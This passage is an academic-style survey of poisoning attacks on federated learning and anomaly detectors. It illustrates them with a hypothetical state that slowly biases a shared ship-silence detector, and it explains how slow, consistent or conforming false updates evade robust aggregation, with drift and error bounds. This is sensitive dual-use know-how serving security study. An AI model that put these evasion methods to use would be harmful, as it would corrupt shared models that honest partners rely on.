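A state might also want the detector to flag its own ships less often and a rival's more often. The closest published work concerns fairness between groups of people, and some of it involves no attacker.

*Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) divided American census data among 51 simulated participants, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. All were honest, and each had 1,000 training records. In one task, the model predicted income. When participants trained alone, the gap between the proportions of men and women who received a favourable prediction averaged 0.167. In the shared model the gap was 0.217, although accuracy had improved from 73.8 to 78.5 per cent. Pooling all the data in one place gave a gap of 0.203, so part of the increase came from the federated method itself.

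Participants with strongly biased data received a fairer model than they could have trained themselves, and those with little bias received a less fair one. Chang and Shokri traced this to a few of the network's weights, about 6 per cent of them in some experiments. Local training at the biased participants enlarged these weights, and averaging spread the change to everyone. By scaling the weights up or down, they could reduce the fairness gap to 0.05, with a 0.6 per cent loss of accuracy, or raise it to 0.96, with an 11 per cent loss.

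The bias did not always spread. In two other tasks, on health insurance and employment, the shared model was fairer on average than the separate ones. Still, this is one of the few experiments that divide data along real political borders, and it showed that a few members' skewed records can affect all the others even when no one intends it.

Meerza and Liu's attack does the same thing on purpose. A dishonest participant first trains honestly, then picks out its records that most hurt the model's performance on the group it wants to harm. It retrains on those records, mainly changing the parts of the network that matter least for everyone else, and adds a penalty that keeps the result close to its honest update. In a test on census data, where each participant had a 20 per cent chance of being dishonest, the gap between white and non-white people rose from 0.25 to 0.41 and accuracy fell from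 83 to 80 per cent.

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, used a simpler method and a setting closer to the shipping example, with ten participants, one or two of them dishonest, and 50 rounds. Normal training looks for the weights *w* that minimise the error, *l(w)*. The dishonest participant instead minimises

l(w) − λ × M(w)

where *M* is the gap between two groups and λ sets how much the participant cares about it. Because of the minus sign, a wider gap counts as an improvement. The gap here is the difference between the proportions of each group that receive a favourable prediction.

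| Census data | No attack | One dishonest | Two dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided at random: gap | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Divided at random: accuracy | 70.8% | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| Divided by a personal attribute: gap | 0.314 | 0.591 | 0.986 |
| Divided by a personal attribute: accuracy | 72.3% | 59.6% | 50.3% |

When participants held similar data, one dishonest member in ten widened the gap by about a fifth, and accuracy did not fall. When their data differed, the gap almost doubled, but accuracy fell by nearly 13 points, which any partner would notice. Kasyap and colleagues attribute the fall to the imbalance in the divided data. Countries are more like the second case, so they may be easier to bias, but an attacker would have to limit the attack to avoid being caught.

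The paper's headline claim that the attack increased bias by up to 90 per cent is misleading. The gap in question rose from 0.001 to 0.010, and the 90 per cent is that increase divided by the final value. On a bank marketing dataset, one dishonest participant raised the gap only from 0.099 to 0.108.

Rules that enforce equal treatment usually reduce a model's accuracy, which can give a participant a reason to cheat. *PFAttack* (Gao, 2024) describes an attacker that bypasses such rules to get a more accurate model. A country could defend a biased detector by pointing out that it makes fewer mistakes overall.

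### Whether false data can do as much as false updates

The attacks by Meerza and Liu and by Kasyap and colleagues are model poisoning, because the participants train dishonestly on genuine records. Meerza and Liu also adapted two data-poisoning attacks for comparison. On the census data, these raised the gap from 0.25 to only 0.27, and accuracy fell further than under the main attack, to 79 and 77 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to false data, because both attacks were developed for centralised training and, as adapted, targeted the gap in the attacker's own records. But it fits an older view that false updates are much more effective than false data.

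That view goes back to two papers from 2018, *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* by Bhagoji and colleagues. In both, a single participant enlarges its update to offset the averaging. If its update counts for a tenth of the average, it multiplies the change it wants by ten, and the full change remains after averaging. Late in training, when honest updates are small, the attacker can replace the shared model with its own in one round. Ordinary training on plausible records rarely produces an update that large.

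A false update can do anything that false data can, because the attacker could train on the false data and send the resulting update. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) uses this to explain why researchers assumed that model poisoning was more effective than data poisoning.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the two are equally powerful. If a participant can steer the shared model to some target with false updates, then a set of false records exists that brings the model as close to that target as the participant likes. The main conditions are:

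- Each participant keeps a personal model, and a penalty for straying too far ties it to the shared one.
- The error function is convex. It has a single valley, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution partway down.
- A participant with enough honest data always gets the personal model it wants, whatever the others send.
- The false updates settle down to a steady value over time.

The proof works backwards from the false update the attacker would send to the personal model that would generate it without tampering. The attacker then makes up questions and answers them as that model would. With enough of these records, correct training produces that model, which then generates the false update.

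Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Ten honest participants had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every digit as the next one up, and nines as zeros. The attack succeeded with 2,000 made-up images against 60,000 honest ones, but some of the made-up images had brightness values that no real image could have. A version restricted to possible values also worked, but needed far more images.

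Deep neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing and a participant therefore has no single preferred model. For these networks, the theorem covers only the last layer, with all the others trained and fixed. Even then, the attacker needs a way to create inputs that the fixed layers turn into exactly the numbers it has chosen.

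The equivalence is easy to see in the ten-country baseline, where a country that wants to send 14.0 hours can write down records that average 14.0. But those records would look absurd, and the theorem shows only that suitable records exist, not that anyone would believe them. For a state that has to stay plausible, false updates may therefore remain stronger than false records in large networks, and neither the proof nor the digit experiment rules this out.

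Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a participant that has poisoned only its data can hand over the entire dataset and prove that it carried out every computation as agreed. Where no outside record of the truth exists, it can also insist that the data are genuine.

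## How small distortions add up over many rounds

The tenth country would have to report an average silence of 14.0 hours to hide its tankers in a single round, and the others would notice. Suppose the coordinator rejects any report more than half an hour from the current baseline. The country can then report 4.5 hours in the first round, which raises the baseline to 4.05, and 4.55 in the second. Every report passes the check, and the baseline keeps rising.

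In a low-and-slow attack, a participant spreads its poisoning over many rounds in steps small enough to pass each round's checks. The attacker always pushes in the same direction, because steps in random directions would mostly cancel. The attack also requires each round to start from the model produced by the previous one, as in federated averaging.

### Boiling-frog attacks

Security researchers studied slow poisoning attacks before federated learning existed. They called these "boiling frog" attacks, after the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in water that heats up slowly.

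Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a slow poisoning attack on a detector meant to spot floods of traffic that overwhelm a target. They used traffic data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. It used four such patterns as its model of normal traffic and raised an alarm when too much of the measured traffic did not fit them.

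The attacker controlled one site and planned to send a flood along one route. In the week before the flood, it sent useless traffic of varying volume along the same route. The detector trained on that week's measurements and learned to treat large swings on the route as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. It missed twice as many when the attacker added 4 per cent to the route's traffic, and 24 per cent when the attacker added 10 per cent.

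In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased the traffic by only 5 per cent a week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50 per cent chance of getting through. The comparison with the one-week attack is not exact, because three such increases could add up to almost 16 per cent. However, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 follow-up, confirms that spreading out the poisoning greatly reduces the traffic an attacker has to add, while making the attack only moderately longer. The Abilene detector was trained on pooled measurements rather than through federated learning, but one dishonest site among twelve is close to one dishonest country among ten.

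*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) describes an attack on a system with no central trainer. File-sharing programs use "network coordinates" to estimate how long a message takes to travel between two computers that have never been in contact. Each computer has a position on an imaginary map, which it adjusts by asking a few others for their positions and timing their replies. To guard against false answers, each computer ignored any that differed too much from earlier ones.

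Chan-Tin and colleagues tested a gradual attack on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. The attackers reported positions that were only slightly wrong, and moved them a little further toward a distant point each time. Each false answer fell within the accepted range and became part of the history the victim used to check the next one. Without attackers, the typical estimate was off by 11 per cent. When attackers controlled 5 per cent of the computers, the error was 28 per cent after two hours and 57 per cent after 14 hours.

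For comparison, they tested attackers that reported random positions to computers with no filter. Even with 11 per cent of the computers dishonest, the error stayed between 20 and 23 per cent. Small lies in a constant direction therefore did more damage to the system with a filter than large random lies did to the one without.

The attackers could not move their victims all the way to the chosen point, because the victims also received updates from honest computers, which pulled them back. How far a slow attack gets depends on how strong the attacker's influence is relative to that of the honest computers.

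### The drift formula

In the shipping example, this balance is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the bias, the difference between the shared baseline and the honest average of 4.0 hours. Let *c* be the largest deviation from the current baseline that passes the coordinator's check. Let *η* (eta) be the fraction of the gap between the baseline and their own data that honest countries close in each round of local training.

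In every round, the dishonest country reports a figure *c* above the current baseline. It has a weight of α, so it raises the baseline by αc. The honest countries train on true records, which move their copies back down by ηd. Their combined weight is 1 − α, so they lower the baseline by (1 − α)ηd. The bias in the next round is therefore

d(t+1) = d(t) × (1 − (1 − α)η) + αc

Take α = 0.1, c = 0.5 hours and η = 0.1. The dishonest country adds 0.05 hours in every round. At first nothing opposes it, because the baseline is still correct and honest training has nothing to correct. As the bias grows, the honest countries remove 9 per cent of it per round. After 10 rounds the bias is about 0.34 hours. It levels off near 0.56, where 9 per cent of the bias equals the 0.05 hours that the dishonest country adds. In general, it settles at

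d(limit) = αc / ((1 − α)η)

The next table gives the bias in hours for different values of η, with α and *c* unchanged.

| Honest countries close | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole gap (η = 1) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| a tenth (η = 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| a twentieth (η = 0.05) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
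| nothing (η = 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | none |

The detector misses tankers that go silent for nine hours once the bias reaches 1.0 hour. If honest countries close a tenth of the gap each round, the bias never reaches that level, however long the dishonest country persists. It takes about 50 rounds if they close a twentieth of the gap, and 20 if they close none of it. In the last of those 20 rounds, the dishonest country reports only 5.45 hours.

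A common precaution can stop honest countries from correcting the baseline. To keep smugglers' voyages out of the training data, a group might accept new records only if the current model classifies them as normal. If the filter excludes unusually short silences as well as long ones, a rising baseline pushes some honest records out of the accepted range. The remaining records are closer to the biased baseline, so the honest countries correct less of the bias. In the extreme case, η falls to zero and the bias grows by 0.05 hours a round without limit.

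Missing data can also let small distortions add up, for example on a route that only one country's ships use. The shared model could drift on that route while staying accurate elsewhere. Slow attacks therefore work best where honest participants have little evidence to correct the distortion, or where the training procedure discards that evidence.

The limit on the bias depends on the ratio of *c* to *η*. Suppose the coordinator asks for less local training, so that honest countries close only half as much of the gap, and also halves the deviation it allows. The bias then takes about twice as long to build up but reaches the same level. To lower that level, the coordinator has to reduce the allowed deviation by a larger proportion than it reduces honest correction.

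The possible bias also depends on the number of rounds. If nothing pulls the baseline back, the eight rounds of the American supercomputer run would permit a bias of 0.4 hours, and the 128 exchanges of the DiLoCo run would permit 6.4 hours. A group that keeps updating its model for years would give a dishonest member many more rounds.

The coordinator could measure the allowance from a fixed point instead of the current baseline. If it always rejected reports above 4.5 hours, the bias could never exceed half an hour, even if honest reports did not correct it. But the coordinator would also reject accurate reports when real conditions changed, for example if a new strait with poor reception opened and the honest average rose to 5.0 hours.

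The formula also assumes that the dishonest country can choose the figure it sends. A ministry that only alters records has less freedom, because the national computing centre trains honestly and moves its copy only a tenth of the way towards the false records. To raise its copy by 0.5 hours, the centre would need records that average 5.0 hours above the current baseline, which is 9.0 hours at the start and nearly 9.6 once the bias has levelled off. These records do not look modest, even though the update does. The rule for a single round gives the same result, since 0.1 times a lie of 5.56 hours is 0.56.

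A country that only falsifies its records can spread the change over many rounds so that each update passes the check, but the bias still cannot exceed α times the size of the lie as long as the honest countries keep training on their own data. To avoid the implausible records, the country would have to send false updates directly.

The dishonest country must also keep misreporting to maintain the bias. If it started reporting honestly when the bias was 0.56 hours, all ten countries would close a tenth of the gap each round, and the bias would fall to 0.19 hours after ten rounds. If η were zero, the bias would stay at 0.56 hours.

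### Bounds on how far a detector can drift

The drift formula is a version of a result that Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for a single detector that keeps learning. This detector uses the average of its training records, called the centre, to represent normal behaviour and flags anything farther from the centre than a fixed radius. For the shipping detector, the centre is the baseline and the radius is the 4-hour margin. The attacker knows the model and can add records but cannot change existing ones.

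The attacker's best strategy is to place every false record exactly on the edge of what the detector accepts, in the direction the attacker wants the centre to move. Each record shifts the centre, and the edge moves with it, so the next record can go a little farther.

Kloft and Laskov first assumed that all new records come from the attacker. How fast the centre moves then depends on how the detector treats old records:

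- **It keeps every record.** If it started with *n* records and the attacker has added *i*, the centre has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving it by one radius takes at least 1.7 times as many false records as there were at the start, and moving it by three radii takes 19 times as many. Each new record counts for less than the one before, because the total keeps growing.
- **It keeps a fixed number.** If it makes room for each new record by removing an average amount of old data, the centre moves by i/n radii. One radius takes *n* false records and three radii take 3*n*. The attacker's progress never slows down.

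A detector that never discards old data is much harder for an attacker to shift, but it also adapts more and more slowly when normal behaviour really changes. Kloft and Laskov point out that this slowness defeats the purpose of continuous learning.

The result is more favourable when the attacker supplies only a fraction of the new records. If this fraction is α and the detector accepts all the honest records, the expected movement of the centre can never exceed

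α / (1 − α) radii

This is the limit in the drift formula, with *c* equal to the radius divided by *n* and *η* equal to 1/*n*. The *n* cancels, so a longer memory slows the attack but does not lower the limit. An attacker with a tenth of the records can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii. In the shipping example, that is 0.44 hours, less than the 1.0 hour needed to hide the tankers. To move the centre by 1.0 hour, the attacker would need a fifth of the records, or two of the ten countries.

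The assumption that the detector accepts all honest records is generous. Once the centre has moved, honest records on the far side fall outside the radius. If the detector rejects them, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack can speed up. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit on false alarms. When the detector flags more than a fraction *f* of honest records, the operator stops the learning and reloads an earlier, safe model. The most the centre can move is then

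(α + f(1 − α)) / ((1 − α)(1 − f)) radii

With α at a tenth and *f* at 0.5 per cent, the limit rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

A limit on false alarms is a safeguard suited to detectors that flag deviations in every direction. The shipping detector flags only long silences, so an upward bias makes it raise fewer alarms, and the limit would never be reached. However, a detector of this kind does not reject honest voyages as its baseline rises, so those voyages keep pulling the baseline down.

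Kloft and Laskov tested their bounds on 2,950 real requests to web servers and 20 types of attack. When the attacker controlled all new data, the number of records it had to replace was at most 35 per cent of the number the detector started with. When it controlled only part of the new data, it needed to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of that data, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation of the attack type that required the largest share, the poisoning failed when the attacker supplied 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 per cent.

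That agreement is encouraging, but it applies to a detector that is itself an average. A neural network's weights have no single centre and radius, so its operator cannot calculate a safe share in the same way. The bound also assumes that honest records bear on the direction of the attack, which would not be true if the attack targeted a route that only one country uses.

### Aggregation rules that forget past rounds

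Many proposed defences replace the weighted average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates, such as the median. Most of these rules use only the current round's updates. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that attackers can exploit this by making small distortions that add up over many rounds.

Honest updates vary from round to round because each participant trains on a random sample of its data. A dishonest participant can add an error small enough to fit within this variation, so a rule that uses only the current round's updates cannot distinguish the error from chance. The error accumulates over many rounds because it always points in the same direction, while the random variation changes direction each round and largely cancels out.

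Karimireddy and colleagues define the rules at risk by a simple test. Suppose somebody shuffled the participants' names in every round, so that nobody could tell which updates came from the same sender. If the rule would still produce the same model, it makes no use of each participant's history. The median passes this test, as do most of the other common robust rules. For any such rule, they showed that there are training problems where the error stays above a certain level, however many rounds the training lasts. This level is proportional to

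δσ² / μ

where δ is the fraction of dishonest participants, σ² measures how much honest updates vary, and μ measures how steeply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best solution. The result resembles the limit in the drift formula. More dishonest participants and more variation to hide in make the damage worse, and a stronger pull toward the right answer reduces it. As μ approaches zero, the error can grow without bound, just as the bias does when η is zero.

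In one experiment, researchers tested robust aggregation rules on colour photographs with 25 participants, five of them dishonest. All the rules they tried, including their own when it kept no history, lost considerable accuracy to an attack that repeated small errors over many rounds.

The theorem does not strictly cover one dishonest country among ten, because its proof requires at least four dishonest participants, and more as the number of rounds increases. The theorem also shows only that some training problems allow the attack. The drift formula illustrates the same mechanism with a single dishonest country, but for a much simpler model.

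The proof also assumes that honest participants all draw their data from the same source and so differ only by chance. An honest participant's deviations would then average out over time, which makes a participant's history very informative about whether it is honest. But a country whose waters differ from the others' would deviate in the same direction every round, much as a dishonest one would.

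Karimireddy and colleagues propose that participants send running averages of their updates and that the coordinator clip the extreme ones, but *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes attacks redesigned to get around this defense.

### PoisonedFL and consistency across rounds

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested how much it matters that an attack keeps the same direction from round to round. They first examined why older attacks did limited damage to defended systems. Those attacks recalculated the most harmful update every round, and its direction kept changing, so much of the damage cancelled out. In one of them, more than 35 per cent of the weights that the attacker had pushed up or down in one round went the opposite way in the next.

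A second older attack was more consistent at first. For almost 1,000 rounds, only about 10 per cent of its directions changed from one round to the next, and the shared model made many errors. Later this share rose above 40 per cent, and the model recovered.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker chooses at random whether to push each weight up or down and keeps that choice throughout training, adjusting only the strength of the push. If the shared model has not moved in the chosen direction, the attacker concludes that the defence is filtering out the malicious updates and makes them smaller. The attacker does not need to know which defence the coordinator uses or what the honest participants send.

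Xie and colleagues tested their multi-round attack against eight defences, and it broke all of them. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* explains how several failed. Two discard suspicious updates, but on a dataset of shopping habits they let through 32 and 44 per cent of the false ones. A third gives each update a trust score by comparing it with one that the coordinator computes from a small clean dataset, but false updates scored about the same as honest ones.

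Another defence flags participants whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, on the theory that each honest participant's updates all reflect the same local data. PoisonedFL's updates are highly consistent, so this defence classified every fake participant as honest. Whether a history of updates helps therefore depends on what the coordinator looks for in it.

Xie and colleagues also designed a defence that checks for the unchanging directions, but they could evade it by reversing a small part of the directions at random in each round. This weakened the attack only slightly.

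The experiments differ from training by a group of states. They simulated 1,200 honest participants and about 240 fake ones, with a tenth taking part in each round. The attacker controlled a sixth of the participants, not far from one country's one-tenth share, but did so through fake participants, which a group of known states would not admit. The training on colour photographs lasted 10,000 rounds, far more than any of the runs between computing centres.

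PoisonedFL also differs in its aim. It ruins the model by moving it a long way in a random direction, whereas a strategic nation wants a working model with one particular bias. On the colour photographs, the model's error rate reached about 90 per cent under several defences, no better than guessing among ten classes. The results support the principle that small, consistent pushes add up even when a defence weakens each one, but they do not show that one state could produce a subtle bias this way.

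### Steering toward a chosen amount of harm

In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that comes closer to a strategic nation's aim, because it deliberately limits the damage. The attacker wants to reduce the shared model's accuracy by a set amount, such as 10 per cent. They suggest that a company might do this to a competitor, since a slightly worse product would arouse less suspicion than a broken one.

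The method, called FedSA, borrows from sliding mode control, which engineers use to keep machines on course despite disturbances. It works on the same principle as a thermostat. The attacker first prepares a reference model with the flaw it wants. In each round, it measures the gap between the shared model and the reference, and then chooses its false update so that the gap shrinks at a planned rate. If honest updates push the shared model away, the next measurement reveals this and the attacker compensates. Ideally, the gap follows

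gap(t) = gap(0) × e^(−kt)

where *k* sets the speed. A small *k* makes the attack slower and harder to notice. The attacker can also change its target during training without preparing a new reference model.

Pan and colleagues tested FedSA on image datasets, with both similar and dissimilar local data. By default, a tenth of the participants were dishonest. They report that FedSA reached its target accuracy and outperformed earlier attacks against a variety of robust aggregation rules. They also prove that it converges on that target. The proof assumes that the combined model responds smoothly to changes in the false update, so it does not cover a rule that abruptly discards an update once it looks suspicious.

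A state in a federated group would have the feedback that this method requires, but the limit in the drift formula would still apply. To hold the baseline at 5.0 hours while honest countries close a tenth of the gap each round, the tenth country would have to report 5.9 hours every time. If the coordinator rejects reports more than half an hour above the baseline, no control method can keep the baseline at 5.0.

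FedSA also relies on false updates, so a ministry that only edits port records could not use it directly. Its published target is overall accuracy, and a 10 per cent loss spread over all kinds of cases would be of little use to a country that wants one type of voyage to pass.

### The dispute over industrial detectors

The strongest evidence that gradual poisoning is not easy comes from industrial plants. Their detectors monitor readings such as water levels and flows, and raise an alarm when these differ from the model's predictions. Pumps wear out and conditions change, so operators retrain the detectors on new readings. An attacker who controls a sensor can try to exploit this retraining, for instance to make the detector accept a false reading that shows a full tank as nearly empty.

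*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) describes an attempt to poison a detector of abnormal sensor readings. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings but reconstructs abnormal ones badly. The attacker knew everything about the model and its training schedule and could falsify sensor readings step by step, but the detector trained only on readings that had not raised an alarm.

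On artificial data, the attacker could get only certain types and sizes of attack past the detector. On data from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for research, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten of the attacks that Kravchik and Shabtai considered relevant. They concluded that neural detectors for physical systems are more robust to poisoning than models that classify images or malware.

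A year later, however, the same two researchers and a third showed that poisoning could succeed on both artificial and real industrial data (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*). They again used two methods. One interpolates, filling in steps between two signals. The other works backwards through the training to calculate how each false reading would change the finished model. They still assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, arguing that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems.

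The later result shows that these detectors can be poisoned gradually, so the earlier failure is not a general guarantee against it. The result does not show that this is easy, because the false readings had to pass as normal in every retraining and the altered detector had to keep accepting genuine readings.

Given these requirements, the shipping example may exaggerate the danger, because its baseline is a single number that the dishonest country can raise without disturbing anything else. In a plant, physical laws connect the readings, so a false water level has to fit the flow through the pumps. A shipping detector that also considered speed, route and cargo would have similar connections, and a country that falsified only the silences might fail to shift it. The protection depends on how closely the other records constrain the false ones. Engineers can predict a tank's level from its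 pumps, but a ship's speed and cargo are much less useful for predicting how long its transmitter was off.

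## Why a slow poisoner can look like an honest outlier

Suppose nine of the ten countries report an average silence of 4.0 hours per voyage, and the tenth reports 7.0. The tenth could be country A, whose report is true because pirates operate off its coast and crews switch off their transmitters to avoid them. It could also be country B. Its ships average 4.0 hours, but a ministry has invented records that match country A's voyage for voyage.

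The correct baseline is the average of the ten true figures, which is 4.3 hours if the tenth member is country A and 4.0 if it is country B. But the coordinator receives the same ten reports in both cases, so any formula it applies to them gives the same result. A baseline of 4.3 would be too lenient if the tenth member is B, and 4.0 would ignore real voyages if it is A. The safest choice is 4.15, which is wrong by 0.15 hours either way. Further rounds of training don't help, because B can keep sending what A would send.

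A gradual change is just as ambiguous. If the tenth country's figure rises from 4.0 to 7.0 over several years, piracy may be getting worse off A's coast, or B's ministry may be adding a few minutes every month.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) make the same argument in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* about any participant whose update looks "weird". The coordinator should ignore the update if it is an attack, but an update that comes from unusual data provides valuable information that nobody else has.

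### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The coordinator has nothing to go on except the ten reports.
2. Country B can send exactly what country A would send.
3. Both explanations are believable before the reports arrive.
4. The correct baseline differs between the two cases.

If all four conditions hold, every formula gives a wrong baseline in at least one of the two cases. A formula that uses random numbers does no better, because it produces each result with the same probability in both cases.

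Outside information, such as satellite data, helps because the coordinator no longer has only the reports to go on. If a satellite picked up a ship's signal during hours that the ministry recorded as silent, the record is false. This check would not expose a country that submits only true records but leaves out its short coastal trips, unless the satellite data also show how many voyages are missing.

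An inspection makes it harder for B to send exactly what A would send. Inspectors can ask for the original recordings from the receiving stations, which A has and B would need to forge as well.

A trusted sample, a small set of records that the group has collected or checked itself, can make one of the explanations hard to believe. If 100 checked voyages from the tenth country average 4.1 hours, a true average of 7.0 is very unlikely. But the sample has to include the tenth country's ships, because voyages from the other nine countries fit both explanations equally well.

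The group could also remove the fourth premise by giving up the single baseline. If the tenth country's report affected only the detector in its own ports, the other nine would use 4.0 hours in either case. They would still stop B's tankers, but they would learn nothing from A about piracy.

### Hiding within honest variation

Honest countries' updates differ from each other, so a dishonest country can avoid standing out by keeping its updates within their usual range. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that does this by changing many weights slightly. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must change some weights a great deal to do harm, and defences looked for such large changes.

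The attack is based on the assumption that honest participants' values for each weight follow a bell curve. The attacker estimates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) from the participants it controls, then sends a value a chosen number of standard deviations from the average.

In one example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 participants and needs two more for a majority. It places its false values 1.75 standard deviations from the average, a distance that only about 4 per cent of values exceed in the chosen direction. At least two honest participants' values will probably be further out. Together with the 24 false values they form a majority, so the median falls on a value the attacker chose.

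Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on colour photographs with 51 participants. About a fifth were dishonest and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Under three rules designed to exclude outliers, the model lost between 45 and 66 per cent of its accuracy. Under a plain average it lost only 28 per cent, because the false updates were diluted by all the honest ones. The outlier rules discarded many honest updates, which gave the false ones more influence.

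Shifts of the same relative size did more harm on a harder task. When Baruch and colleagues moved every participant's weights by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.0 per cent at classifying handwritten digits and from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent at classifying photographs. They attribute this to honest participants disagreeing more on the photographs, which lets an attacker make larger changes without standing out.

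The participants in these experiments all held similar data, and the attacker controlled several of them, so it could estimate how much updates varied. A single country cannot see how far apart the others' updates are. It could split its own records into parts and compare the updates they produce, but this would miss the differences between countries. The country would therefore probably underestimate the variation and attack more cautiously than necessary.

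*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) tested an attack in a setting much closer to the ten-country example. Ten participants took part in every round, and one was dishonest. It tried to plant a backdoor that would make the shared model misclassify images with a small white square in the corner. It trained both to learn the backdoor and to stay close to the previous shared model, and it adjusted the balance between these two aims every round.

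To do this, the attacker needed to know whether the coordinator had accepted its last update. The attacker trained six small models on its own data, three with the backdoor and three without, and used them to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It then applied the classifier to the new shared model. It put more effort into looking ordinary in the next round if there was little sign of the backdoor, and more into the backdoor if the signs were strong. A member state could do the same, because it receives the shared model after every round.

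The table shows how often the backdoor worked on colour photographs.

| How the coordinator combines updates | Ordinary backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.6% | not tested |
| Keeps the single most typical update (Krum) | 3.1% | 100% |
| Averages the three most typical updates (Multi-Krum) | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Takes the median of each weight | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Takes the geometric median of whole updates (RFA) | 43.4% | 45.7% |

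The aggregation rules that worked best against the ordinary backdoor failed most completely against the adaptive one. Krum keeps one update and discards the rest, so an attacker whose update looks typical enough to be chosen replaces the entire shared model. The adaptive backdoor added little against rules that the ordinary one already defeated.

These figures are best cases, because McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring closeness to the shared model and reported the most successful one for each rule. With one of the other measures, the attack on Krum worked only 2.5 per cent of the time. A real attacker that did not know the rule would have to guess which measure to use, or experiment. The participants also held similar data, so the experiment does not show how the attack would work among countries.

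Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* that every defence draws a boundary around the updates it trusts. Some defences discard everything outside the boundary, while others gradually reduce an update's influence. Their attacker estimates where the boundary lies, picks an update near it, and changes the direction of some of its weights. It chooses similar directions each round so that the effects add up.

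The researchers tested their attack against 13 aggregation rules, including the plain average, on three image datasets. On colour photographs, the model's error rate reached 90 per cent under seven of the rules, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Two defences, FLAME and RoseAgg, kept it to 18 and 20 per cent. The boundary is therefore harder to exploit under some rules than others. The experiment simulated at least 1,000 participants, and the paper gives the attacker's share only as less than half, so it is hard to say what an attacker controlling a tenth of them would achieve. The attack was also meant to ruin the model, which a strategic nation would want to avoid.

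All three attacks rely on false updates designed to look honest. A ministry that only edits records may not need to disguise its update, because training correctly on the edited records produces the update that a country whose real records looked the same would send.

### The lower bound on error

How much harm an attacker can do in this way depends on how much honest participants differ. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any training method, there are problems on which the error stays above a level proportional to

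δζ² / μ

where δ is again the fraction of dishonest participants and μ the pull toward the best solution. The new term, ζ² (zeta squared), is the variance between honest participants, meaning the average squared distance of their updates from the mean update.

The variance here comes from real differences between participants, so it does not average out over time, unlike the chance variance in the formula for rules that forget past rounds.

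The proof generalizes the two-country argument. In one case, everyone is honest and a fraction δ of the participants have unusual data. In the other, the same fraction are attackers pretending to have such data. The method receives identical information in both cases, but the best solution differs between them.

With country A in the group, nine of the ten true averages are 4.0 hours and one is 7.0, so their variance is 0.81. Multiplying by δ = 0.1 gives 0.081. The square root, which converts this back into hours, is 0.28, close to the 0.3-hour gap between the two correct baselines.

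The theorem assumes that each participant's error function is smooth and has a single valley, which is not true of deep neural networks. It also assumes that the variance between honest participants stays below a fixed limit whatever the model's weights are. The theorem describes the worst case, so some groups of countries may face a smaller error.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this last assumption fails even for fitting a straight line to data. They let the variance grow when the model is far from a good solution:

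variance between honest updates ≤ G² + B² × (size of the average honest update)²

*G* measures the disagreement that remains at the best solution, and *B* how quickly disagreement grows away from it. If *f* of *n* participants are dishonest, no method can guarantee an error below

G² / (8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

If one country in ten is dishonest, the last fraction is 1/(8 − B²). It equals one eighth when B² is 0, one quarter when B² is 4, and 1 when B² is 7. When B² reaches 8, no guarantee is possible. Theorists had previously thought that guarantees became impossible when half the participants were dishonest, but under the new assumption that share is 1/(2 + B²), which can be much lower.

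An experiment by Allouah and colleagues supports the lower figure. They gave each of ten honest participants images of only one handwritten digit, then added dishonest participants. Four robust aggregation rules all failed once the dishonest share exceeded a quarter. One dishonest country in ten is below that level, but a government that controlled three of twelve members would have exactly a quarter.

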